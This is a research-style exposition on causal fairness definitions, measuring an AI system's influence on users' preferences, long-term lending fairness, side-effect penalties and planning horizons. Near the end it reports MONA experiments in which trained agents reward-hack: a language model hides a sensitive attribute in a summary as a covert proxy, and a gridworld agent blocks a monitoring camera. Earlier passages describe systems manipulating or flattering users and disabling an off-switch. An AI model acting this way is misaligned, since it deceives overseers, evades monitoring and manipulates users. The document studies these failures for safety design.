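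Both scores violate separation, and subtracting G from each score fixes this. In the financial records case, the result is X₂, a sensible score. In the wealth case, the result is X₃ − G, so members of the wealthier group need two more units of wealth than other applicants to get the same score, even though wealth alone determines who repays.

The coin construction has the same limitation. Suppose two assistants each raise support for a new motorway from 30% to 60% of their users, one by explaining accurate cost estimates and the other by making up false ones. The coin and the users' opinions have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the measured influence is the same.

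### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Everitt and colleagues later connected this definition to response incentives.

In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red is X = G + U, where U is aggressiveness and G is now 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. The insurer sees a driver with G = 1 and X = 1.5, and checks its prices in three steps:

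1. Infer the hidden cause from the data: U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
2. Change G to 0 in the model and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate: X would have been 0.5.

An insurer that prices by X alone charges this driver for a score of 1.5 instead of 0.5. Pricing by X − G gives 0.5 in both cases. Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary linear regression finds the fair rule if it has both X and G, but finds the unfair rule if race is deleted. More generally, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute does not affect.

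The calculation depends on the equation X = G + U, which no experiment can fully confirm. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, explains why in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

For example, suppose test scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0, and an applicant scores 1.5. If each person would get the same score in either group, this applicant's counterfactual score is also 1.5. If a person's scores in the two groups are unrelated, the counterfactual score is 0 on average. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would produce the same data in both cases, because it would observe each person in only one group.

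### Allowing some routes

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of race on a prediction, while *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) rules out only those along causal paths that someone has labelled unfair. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) notes that this labelling depends on ethical standards and context.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and their scores on a standardized test. Preparation also affects the scores. The college sees only race and test score. It might accept the effect of race through preparation but reject the direct effect of opportunities on scores, which could reflect access to test coaching.

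Suppose good opportunities raise an applicant's preparation from 50 to 70, and coaching adds another 10 points to the score. An applicant from the disadvantaged group has neither advantage and scores 50. Under counterfactual fairness, we compare that score with 80, which the applicant would have had with both better preparation and coaching. If the college objects only to the coaching, we keep preparation at 50 and compare the score with 60.

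### Policies that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues then prove that several causal definitions usually lead to bad policies, even by the standards of people who value diversity. They consider a college with limited places and people who judge its policy. The proof assumes that these people agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all and how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about how much diversity matters. It also assumes that applicants' value to the college varies smoothly, so that no large number of them have exactly the same value.

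For almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies one of these definitions is then strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that the college has another feasible policy that every one of these people prefers. "Almost every" means that a population picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception. The result covers causal versions of separation and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness.

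The result is less surprising when we count the conditions a policy must meet. With two groups, an efficient policy sets one cut-off for each group. A causal version of separation requires both groups to have the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same rate among those who would not. The limit on places adds a third condition, so a policy with only two cut-offs can meet all three only by coincidence.

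The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants and counted each admitted student from the disadvantaged group as worth an extra quarter of a graduate. For every fairness definition they tested, another policy produced more graduates and more diversity than the best policy the definition permitted. Under counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the best permitted policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

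To see why, consider the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Path-specific fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance across the test scores this applicant could have had in the other group. The average can equal the maximum only if every one of those scores also gives the maximum chance. If every test score is possible after the change of group, then everyone in the other group has the maximum chance, and the same argument shows that everyone in the applicant's own group does too. If the college also considered age, and race did not affect age, it could choose by age alone.

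There are exceptions. If changing race along the forbidden route always shifted the score by exactly 10 points, as in the coaching example, the college could use cut-offs 10 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. An efficient policy can also satisfy a weaker definition, which requires only that rejected applicants in each group would have graduated at the same rate if admitted. It does not do so in their admissions example.

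The theorem also assumes that people's preferences between policies depend only on who is admitted. This leaves out people who think it is wrong in itself for race to affect admission through biased tests, and who might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it.

### Responses to the result

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) accepts that counterfactual fairness can force a useless policy, and proposes testing the college's goal for fairness instead of its policy. The college first names the essential features of an applicant, such as ability. Its goal is fair if someone who already knew these features would gain nothing by also learning the applicant's group. A college that values only ability passes this test. If teachers inflate one group's grades, its best policy is to subtract the inflation, even though this means using group membership.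 If, in this example, chance also affects the two groups' grades separately, counterfactual fairness would require the college to ignore grades.

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes a causal criterion under which patients who would benefit equally from a treatment must have the same chance of getting it, whatever their sex. In the paper's example, surgery helps the most severely ill patients most, and more men are severely ill. The best policy treats everyone above a certain severity. This meets the criterion, but women are 50 percentage points less likely than men to have surgery.

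Among the patients whose lives surgery would save, the policy treats seven eighths of the men but only half of the women. This violates a stricter criterion, one of several that Nilforoshan and colleagues studied. Plecko and Bareinboim reply that doctors cannot know in advance which patients surgery would save. The hospital can then examine why men benefit more and decide whether any of the reasons are discriminatory.

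Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions, though not in answer to the theorem. Counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and a college can add other considerations, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it turns predictions into decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the definition directly to decisions.

These proposals make the damage avoidable, but the college or hospital must still choose which features are essential or which routes are discriminatory. The proposals also don't remove the general conflict between fairness and utility. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates how much accuracy a model loses when its designer blocks each causal route, and finds that the two goals almost always conflict on real datasets.

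A constraint on influence can also lead to a policy that nobody wants. For example, the AI tutor's pupil might want lessons in fractions beforehand and be glad of them afterwards, but a constraint that protects all beliefs would still forbid them. This example is a derivation, and no comparable theorem exists for agents. The proof for admissions doesn't carry over, because it relies on cut-offs and a limited number of places.

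### Acceptable routes to a changed belief

For an agent, the designer has to decide which routes from its actions to Z should be allowed. The assistants that discuss the motorway, for example, can change a user's opinion through accurate cost estimates, which improve the user's understanding, or through flattery, which makes the user trust the assistant more. A designer could credit the agent for changes in opinion that come through understanding, and score it as though the user's trust had followed its default course.

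But an assistant can also mislead with true statements. It might present ten accurate figures in favour of the motorway and omit ten against it. In a diagram with a single node for understanding, this influence follows the permitted path. Adding a node for balance would help, but someone would have to define a balanced selection. The same problem arises in fairness when an apparently legitimate feature carries a bias, as degree scores did in the example from Ashurst and colleagues.

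Carroll and colleagues point out that people's judgments about influence can depend on details the mathematics leaves out. In one of their examples, changing the story but not the formal structure can make objectionable influence look desirable.

Suppose an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI trainer can get Diana to exercise. Both people object at first to what the system does, and both approve once it has changed them. Most people would probably forbid the first influence and allow the second, but Bob's and Diana's ratings alone don't explain why. The two lending worlds have the same statistics but different causes, whereas in Bob's and Diana's cases even the formal model of how actions change preferences can be the same.

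### Four baselines

Measuring influence also requires choosing a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to define how Z would have developed without the agent's influence, and Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline. The choice of baseline can change both the size and the direction of the measured influence.

Suppose 10% of a news site's readers have narrow tastes when the site installs a recommender, and 20% do a year later. The figures in the table are invented.

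| Baseline | Narrow tastes after a year under the baseline | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen state: tastes stay as they were | 10% | +10 points |
| Trusted policy: editors choose the articles | 15% | +5 points |
| Doing nothing: the site makes no recommendations | 20% | 0 |
| Forecast of natural change, based on old surveys | 25% | −5 points |

A frozen state is the easiest baseline because the designer only has to record Z once, but it counts natural changes in Z as the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it as a rough substitute when Z is unlikely to change much.

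Farquhar and colleagues consider a trusted policy the most principled baseline. The designer has to simulate how that policy would affect readers, and any effect it has counts as normal. If the trusted policy is the editors' own and they like scandal, the recommender can serve as much scandal as they would, and its measured influence will be zero.

It's often unclear what doing nothing means. A site without recommendations still has to put its articles in some order, and bored readers may leave for a rival site. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice and advise more caution where it is especially hard. They also note that people's natural development is not always good for them. If readers' tastes would have narrowed anyway, a recommender that narrows them just as much appears to have no influence.

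A forecast requires only a rule for how Z usually changes, but any error in the rule is counted as influence. In the table, the old surveys overestimate how many readers would have developed narrow tastes, so the recommender appears to have broadened their tastes.

If the site kept updating the forecast with surveys of the recommender's readers, the baseline would also depend on the agent's actions, and the agent could regain its incentive to control Z.

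### Why experiments can't isolate one route

A randomized trial can measure a recommender's total effect on its readers' tastes. But a path-specific objective requires estimating how many clicks the recommender would have received if those tastes had developed differently, which a trial generally can't do.

Suppose a recommender chooses between scandal and variety, and the choice affects how often readers visit the site, which is part of the ordinary state S. More visits directly bring more clicks, which the designer accepts, but they also narrow readers' tastes, which the designer wants to leave out of the score. To score scandal, the designer must estimate the clicks from readers who visit as often as they would under scandal, but whose tastes develop as if they visited as often as they would under variety. This requires two different values for the same reader's visits, but a real reader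 has only one.

Researchers call a variable like this a recanting witness because it behaves differently on the two routes, like a witness who changes their testimony. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), when every variable is observed and the random influences on different variables are independent, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reports a similar result for more general cases, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes these effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues note that their objectives face this problem whenever effects extend beyond one step.

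The following invented case shows what the data leave open. Under either policy, half the readers visit daily and develop narrow tastes, while the rest visit rarely and keep broad tastes. Daily visitors bring 10 clicks a week if their tastes are narrow and 4 if they are broad. Rare visitors bring none. A trial therefore finds an average of 5 clicks per reader under both policies, and at least two explanations fit:

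- The same people visit daily under both policies. Their tastes would have narrowed under variety too, so the path-specific score for scandal is 5.
- The people who visit daily under scandal are those who would visit rarely under variety. Their tastes would have stayed broad, so each brings only 4 clicks and the average score is 2.

A larger trial would not show which explanation is right, because each reader would still experience only one policy. Trying both policies on the same reader in turn would not show it either, because the first could change how the reader responds to the second.

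### Assumptions, bounds and simulation

A designer can fill the gap with an assumption, for example that a reader's visits under one policy are independent of their visits under the other. The score for scandal would then be 3.5. Even routes without a recanting witness usually need some assumption of this kind. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out the conditions for estimating one such route. They include that certain variables have no hidden common causes and that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. A trial can't test that independence, because each person can be observed in only one of those worlds.

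Another option is to calculate the range of answers that fit the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for causal measures of fairness. In the example, the score for scandal lies between 2 and 5. Variety, the default, scores exactly 5, so the range is enough to show that scandal can at best tie with it.

A simulation can give an exact answer. The designer can run the same simulated reader once under each policy, with the same random numbers, and combine the visits from one run with the tastes from the other. But whoever wrote the simulation has already decided how each reader's behaviour under one policy relates to their behaviour under the other, and the simulation can't show that real readers behave this way.

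Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent with wrong estimates may choose poor articles, but that all their approximations still remove the control incentive.

### Whose preferences should count?

If Z is a person's preferences, the designer also has to decide which version of those preferences to use when judging the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, but the assistant cannot follow both.

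Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, six of which differ in who should judge. The table applies these six to Bob, who rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 in his original state and at +100 once he believes them. The scores are for ten exposures, with doing nothing counted as zero.

| Who judges | Score for ten exposures | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | Exposes him |
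| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | Exposes him |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | Nothing |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −1,000 | Nothing |
| One version of Bob chosen by the designer | +1,000 or −1,000 | Depends on the choice |
| Every possible Bob | +1,000 and −1,000 | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare several of these objectives with existing training methods. A recommender trained on clicks resembles the first row, because readers click according to their current tastes. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A language model can then earn a higher reward by persuading them with flattery or a show of authority, or by hiding information. Judging by final preferences gives the system the most freedom. Even if it has only one step, it is rewarded for converting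 Bob, because the converted Bob approves.

Relying on the person's initial preferences works for Bob only because he starts out sceptical. If he already believed conspiracy theories when the designer recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest, it would draw him back in, despite his current preferences.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording Bob's preferences again from time to time may not help, since he will ask for more of the same as long as he remains a believer. They describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If a user initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them without the chatbot.

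Judging the influence by the preferences Bob would have had without the system avoids this problem, because in the example he stops believing when the system leaves him alone. But this standard also rules out helping people develop in ways they would not have managed on their own.

An agent judged by someone's initial preferences may also change those preferences, as with Derek, the reluctant poet. Suppose his original self rates each step towards poetry at +10, an invented figure, and his later self rates each step at −10, as before. Over ten steps, the assistant scores 100 by his original preferences. But as Derek lives through those steps, he rates the first at +10 and the other nine at −10, so his own ratings add up to −80.

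If Derek came to hate poetry so much that he rated each step at −1,000, the assistant's score would still be 100. Carroll and colleagues note that this kind of influence can also happen when the designer chooses one version of a person as the correct judge, such as the person without their cognitive biases.

### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that does not single out one version of the person. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

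EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ.

θ is a possible state of mind, and EU_θ is the total rating that a person in that state would expect to give. A state is reachable if some policy of the system could bring the person into it. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one for which no alternative would raise EU_θ for one θ without lowering it for another. Nilforoshan and colleagues used the same idea of a Pareto improvement to compare people with different preferences, but here we apply it to different versions of one person.

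This standard permits influence, unlike the hard constraint, which usually left agents doing nothing in the paper's small examples. It lets a tutor teach fractions if both the pupil who does not know them and the pupil who does would approve.

Its main weakness is that the versions may disagree so much that doing nothing is the only option that passes, as happens with Bob. The definition also gives a veto to versions that count only because the system could create them. Suppose a tutor could manipulate a pupil into hating mathematics. The version of the pupil who hates mathematics would rate fractions lessons low, which would block the lessons even if the tutor never manipulated the pupil.

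The standard ignores the preferences of a wiser version of the person if no available policy can produce that version. It also depends on a baseline, because it compares every policy with doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, the designer should reconsider whether to build the system.

The standard does not directly consider how someone's preferences changed. Diana might welcome a trainer who explains the benefits of exercise and resent one who tricks her into the same habit. In the paper's model, people can rate what the system does but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of that change, which could record whether someone accepts a particular kind of influence. The designer would still have to decide which of these ratings to use, because a successful trick might also change how Diana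 feels about being tricked.

### What a perfect simulator would leave open

A perfect simulator of every reader would show a designer how tastes would have developed under any policy, how much of the change came through each route, and how every version of each reader would rate the result. Better estimators bring designers closer to this information, but recanting witnesses limit how close they can get.

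The simulator could predict how editors would affect readers, and that Bob will approve after his conversion. It would not show whether political opinions belong in Z, whether a one-sided selection of true facts is an acceptable way to change them, whether the editors should be the standard, or whether Bob's approval should count. Carroll and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own examples. They find no neat solution even when they assume complete knowledge of people's stated preferences and how these change. In the fairness literature, Silva likewise calls the choice of protected attributes a value judgment that should not be left to an automated procedure.

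A designer who freezes readers' preferences because they are easy to record may not notice that this means judging the recommender by people's old tastes. The company may also benefit from the baseline it chooses. With the invented figures for the news site, a company that reported only the comparison with old surveys could say that its recommender had broadened readers' tastes. Reporting all four comparisons would show readers and regulators how much that conclusion depends on the baseline.

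## What do these constraints do over repeated decisions?

Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so today's approvals help determine who qualifies next year. A lender can therefore satisfy a fairness constraint in every round and still leave the protected group worse off over time. Similarly, an AI agent that stays within a daily limit on its influence can still change its users greatly over a year.

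### Credit scores after one round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of lending to two groups. Each applicant's credit score determines ρ, their chance of repaying. The lender approves everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between the groups. In the paper's experiment, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so the expected change is

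75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

This is positive if ρ is above two thirds. Refused applicants' scores stay the same on average.

In one version, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects a profit only if the borrower's probability of repaying, ρ, is above 0.8. A lender without a fairness constraint then refuses everyone whose score would probably fall and some people whose score would probably rise. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender never lowers a group's average score if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's score on average.

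A parity constraint usually makes the lender approve more people in the disadvantaged group. The first extra loans go to people the lender had been too cautious to approve, which raises the group's average score. Later loans go to people who will probably default. For example, the group might have 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 40% chance.

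| Loans to the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20, the lender's own choice | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.3 |
| 60 | +2.3 |
| 70 | −3.8 |

At about 64 loans, the average score does not change. Equal approval rates can therefore raise the group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on the rate the lender chooses.

The lender's choice of approval rate depends partly on the size of the disadvantaged group. Suppose 70% of the other group have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. If the lender earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, a loan to one of the 70% earns $0.75 on average, while a loan to someone in the disadvantaged group with a 40% chance of repaying loses $2 on average. If the disadvantaged group makes up 18% of the population, the profits outweigh the losses and the lender approves 70% of both groups, so the disadvantaged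 group's scores fall. If it makes up 30%, the losses are too large, so the lender approves only 40% of both groups, and the disadvantaged group's scores rise by more than they would without the constraint.

Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, changed it about as much as lending without a constraint did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither constraint lowered the average, because the lender's greater caution left it more room to expand lending safely.

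The scores are real, but the changes in them after repayment or default are assumptions. The paper finds no general rule for choosing between the two criteria. Equal opportunity can make a lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. Both criteria are more likely to help if the lender underestimates that group's ability to repay.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead maximize the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting its own loss of profit. In the example with 100 people, the lender would make 40 loans if that kept its loss within the limit, whatever the other group's approval rate. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training a classifier to be as accurate as possible while constraining its later effects. Both approaches require estimating how decisions affect people.

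An influence constraint already has this form, because it restricts what happens to the protected component Z rather than which actions the agent takes. But it avoids the lender's mistake only if the designer measures Z late enough for the effects to appear. For example, ten days of scandal coverage may narrow a reader's tastes even if a survey on the second day shows no change.

### Fairness over many rounds

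*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) extends the lending model to many rounds using ML-fairness-gym, a toolkit for simulating repeated decisions (Srinivasan, 2020). A lender that followed equal opportunity produced a wider gap in credit scores between groups than one that only maximized profit. It also gave the disadvantaged group more loans in total, so whether that group was better off depends on whether loans or credit scores better measure its welfare.

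They also found that equal opportunity in every round does not produce equal opportunity over the whole run. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good borrowers from each group in the first year and 80% in the second:

| | Good borrowers, year 1 | Good borrowers, year 2 | Approved over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 | 20 | 56% |
| Group b | 20 | 80 | 74% |

The groups have equal rates in each year, but more of group a's good borrowers applied in the stricter year. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in separate datasets changes when they are combined.

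Researchers have since trained reinforcement learning agents under both kinds of constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) maximize a lender's total reward while requiring equal approval rates, or equal opportunity, at every step. The lender has to learn how its decisions change applicants, so it will break the constraint at first. They prove that these violations and the lost reward shrink as the lender gains experience. But they note that stepwise fairness does not solve the problem Liu and colleagues identified, which arises because the lender's reward differs from the group's well-being.

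In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues instead limit the total disparity over a whole run. A lender can then give up some reward, or accept some inequality, early on if that leads to a better situation later. Disparity can also refer to the population itself, such as a difference in how many people in each group qualify for a loan. Under the paper's assumptions, the total excess over the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of training episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

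A limit on the total can still permit severe unfairness for a short time. One of the paper's measures is the squared difference between approval rates. A gap of 10 percentage points in each of 100 rounds adds up to 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same total as a single round in which the lender approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. *Constructive Alignment* avoids this problem by capping preference change at each step as well as in total.

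In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a penalty that adds the gap between two groups' past rewards to the gap between their expected future rewards. They tested it in a game where some agents moved more slowly than others and in a simulated hospital where some patients needed help to move around. The penalty made the results fairer but reduced efficiency.

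### Equal decisions and unequal wealth

In *Simulating Eutopia* (July 2026), Palit, Das and colleagues compared constraints on decisions with constraints on wealth in a simulated loan market. The market had 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men started out wealthier. Borrowers who repaid became wealthier. People applied more often if their group was wealthier or had recently received loans.

The table shows results for a lender that learned how its policy affects who applies. Profit is in millions, and all figures are averages over ten runs.

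| Penalty on | Lender's profit | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Gap in approval of good borrowers | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The approval penalty had little effect on the wealth gap. The lender soon approved good borrowers in both groups at nearly the same rate, so the penalty stopped affecting its behaviour. But men filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. As men became wealthier and applied more often, women gradually stopped applying. By the end, 1.8% of women received a loan in each 200-step episode. The penalty on the wealth gap, however, kept affecting the lender because the gap would have reopened without it.

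An ordinary learning algorithm did much worse with the same penalty on wealth. It earned 0.37 million, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. Measuring the right outcome is therefore not enough if the lender cannot learn to control it.

The simulation also favours the wealth penalty in two ways. First, the researchers judged the lenders partly by the same gap that the penalty targets. Second, defaulting did not make borrowers poorer, so excessive lending could not harm them as it can in the model of Liu and colleagues. The results still show how a lender can meet a constraint on its decisions while inequality grows.

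People leaving can also distort an influence penalty. Suppose 10 of 100 readers would have narrow tastes under the baseline, but a trained recommender narrows the tastes of 60. If 55 of those 60 get bored and stop visiting, a survey of the remaining 45 readers finds five with narrow tastes, or 11%, which is close to the baseline's 10%. To measure the agent's influence, the site has to follow everyone who started, including those who left. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, model similar departures in lending, where applicants opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers.

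### Small permitted changes add up

Suppose a designer lets a recommender raise the share of readers with narrow tastes by at most one percentage point a day, compared with doing nothing that day. The share starts at 10% and would stay there without the recommender. If the recommender uses its full allowance each day, the share reaches 60% after 50 days, even though the recommender never exceeded the daily limit.

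Each day's comparison starts from the readers as they are that morning, so the baseline already includes the influence of previous days. The best possible classifier could correctly identify the policy only 50.5% of the time from one day's change, but 75% of the time from the readers' tastes after 50 days.

More generally, if the agent shifts the distribution of Z by at most ε at each step, measured by total variation distance, then the total shift after T steps is at most Tε. A designer who wants to limit the total shift to five percentage points over a year could set a daily limit of 5/365, or about 0.014 points. But a shift that small is almost impossible to measure. To detect it at two standard errors, the site would need about 38 million readers under each policy, compared with about 350 to detect a five-point difference at the end of the year.

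The total may be much smaller if people recover. If a tenth of the accumulated change fades each day, a daily push of one point levels off at ten points. A daily limit therefore protects Z better when the agent's effects wear off quickly, but a designer has to find out whether they do.

### Offsetting and interference

Measuring the total change from a fixed baseline catches this accumulation, but it can give the agent a reason to undo good effects (offsetting) or prevent changes that other people make (interference). Researchers know both failures from work on side-effect penalties, which discourage an agent from disturbing its surroundings while it does a task.

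*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested both in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent interferes by taking the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

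In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start, the intact vase counts as a change. So the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

A stepwise baseline avoids both failures by comparing the agent's action at each step with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current situation. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back would count as a new effect. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by taking it.

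Krakovna and colleagues combined this baseline with a measure called relative reachability. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, with 1 for immediately and 0 for never. If x is the actual state, x′ is the baseline state and there are N possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ_s max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0).

The agent is penalized for every state that has become harder to reach than under the baseline. In the gridworlds, the combination avoided interference and offsetting.

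A comparison after only one step can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, but it will break even if the agent does nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulations, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the current step on.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a stepwise baseline with a different measure. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalize any change in how well it could pursue them:

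Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|.

Here Q_i is the return the agent could get on goal i after taking action a, or doing nothing, in state s. The method passed all five of their gridworld tests. A version with a fixed do-nothing baseline failed the offsetting test, and one that used the starting state failed the interference test. Relative reachability failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can do, and relative reachability penalizes only losses, while Turner and colleagues' measure also penalizes gains.

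These methods limit an agent's general effect on the world and may not protect a particular Z. A recommender could narrow its readers' tastes without changing how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals. To protect those tastes, the designer would have to choose auxiliary goals that depend on them. Like empowerment, the measure describes what the agent could do.

### What the stepwise baseline gives up

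An AI tutor can show the same failure, in a derived example with invented numbers. The tutor earns 100 points when a pupil passes a fractions test. A penalty subtracts one point for each day the pupil knows more than they would have without the tutor. Suppose 200 days remain after the test. The tutor would lose 200 points by leaving the knowledge intact but only 5 by confusing the pupil until they forget fractions, so it confuses the pupil.

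With a stepwise baseline, the tutor might instead lose 20 points once, when the pupil learns fractions. It would lose another 20 if it later made the pupil forget them, so it has no reason to make the pupil forget.

But some offsetting is good. In a 2020 follow-up, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected damage when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce that penalty. A fixed do-nothing baseline would encourage the agent to close the door. Choosing a baseline is not enough to get the agent to save the vase in both cases, by leaving it off the belt and by closing the door.

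Penalizing the news recommender only once also brings back an earlier problem, because if it plans far enough ahead, it will narrow the reader's tastes despite the penalty. Penalizing it for every day that the tastes stay narrow prevents this, but can also make it reverse changes that were good for the reader.

One solution, again a derivation, is to penalize the agent for all the expected future days at once. Over H days, scandal gains the recommender 3H − 40 clicks. A penalty of three clicks for each of the H − 10 days after the change totals 3H − 30, which is always more than the gain. The agent recovers none of the penalty if the reader's tastes later broaden, so it has no reason to reverse the change. But the designer has to forecast how long the change will last, and an agent could benefit from any forecast that is too short.

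### Planning further ahead

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans seems simpler than adjusting the penalty. It can help because, as Carroll and colleagues proved, influence that raises the reward per step always produces a net gain in reward over a long enough horizon. The news recommender gains from scandal only if it plans at least 14 days ahead, so a 13-day horizon removes the incentive.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that some influence takes many steps. An agent can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training never considers more than five steps, but the same limit also prevents it from learning to teach a difficult subject in ten steps.

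A short horizon can also make influence more attractive because it leaves out later harms, such as users losing trust, as in their clickbait example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user clicks on five news stories or eight clickbait stories a day. After seeing clickbait, the user clicks on only two news stories or three clickbait stories a day.

An agent that considers only today chooses clickbait. An agent that plans two days ahead shows news today, because news followed by clickbait brings 5 + 8 = 13 clicks, while clickbait on both days brings 8 + 3 = 11. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it keeps postponing the clickbait and shows news every day. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

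With these numbers, a horizon between 2 and 13 days would avoid both clickbait and scandal. Such a range may not exist on a real site. If scandal became worthwhile on the second day, or clickbait took a month to damage trust, every horizon would encourage one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon cannot reliably remove all incentives for influence.

It may also be unclear how far ahead a system plans. The networks in the recommender simulation described earlier learned only from immediate clicks, but replacing the worst of them could still favour long-term influence.

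### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") combines a short horizon with an overseer's foresight by adding the overseer's approval to the reward for each step. In the clickbait example, clickbait brings three more clicks today than news does, so an overseer who expects it to damage trust can prevent it by lowering its approval by more than the value of three clicks.

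The overseer has to base approval on a forecast. If the overseer waits to see how well a plan works before approving its early steps, the steps that set up a successful manipulation will be approved, and the agent will again have a reason to plan ahead.

The MONA paper also includes an experiment that involves proxies. A language model summarizes a loan application and then makes a decision based only on its summary. It is rewarded for matching decisions that depend partly on a sensitive attribute, which it is supposed to leave out of the summary. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the attribute in the summary's wording, creating a proxy that it then used when making the decision. MONA prevented this by not rewarding the model for writing summaries that made the later decision more accurate.

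MONA doesn't remove proxies that an honest summary would contain anyway. If an applicant's address is relevant and also reveals their race, the model can still use the address in its decision.

The third experiment uses a gridworld where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and then push in others for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Blocking the camera brought no immediate reward, and the overseer had no reason to approve of it.

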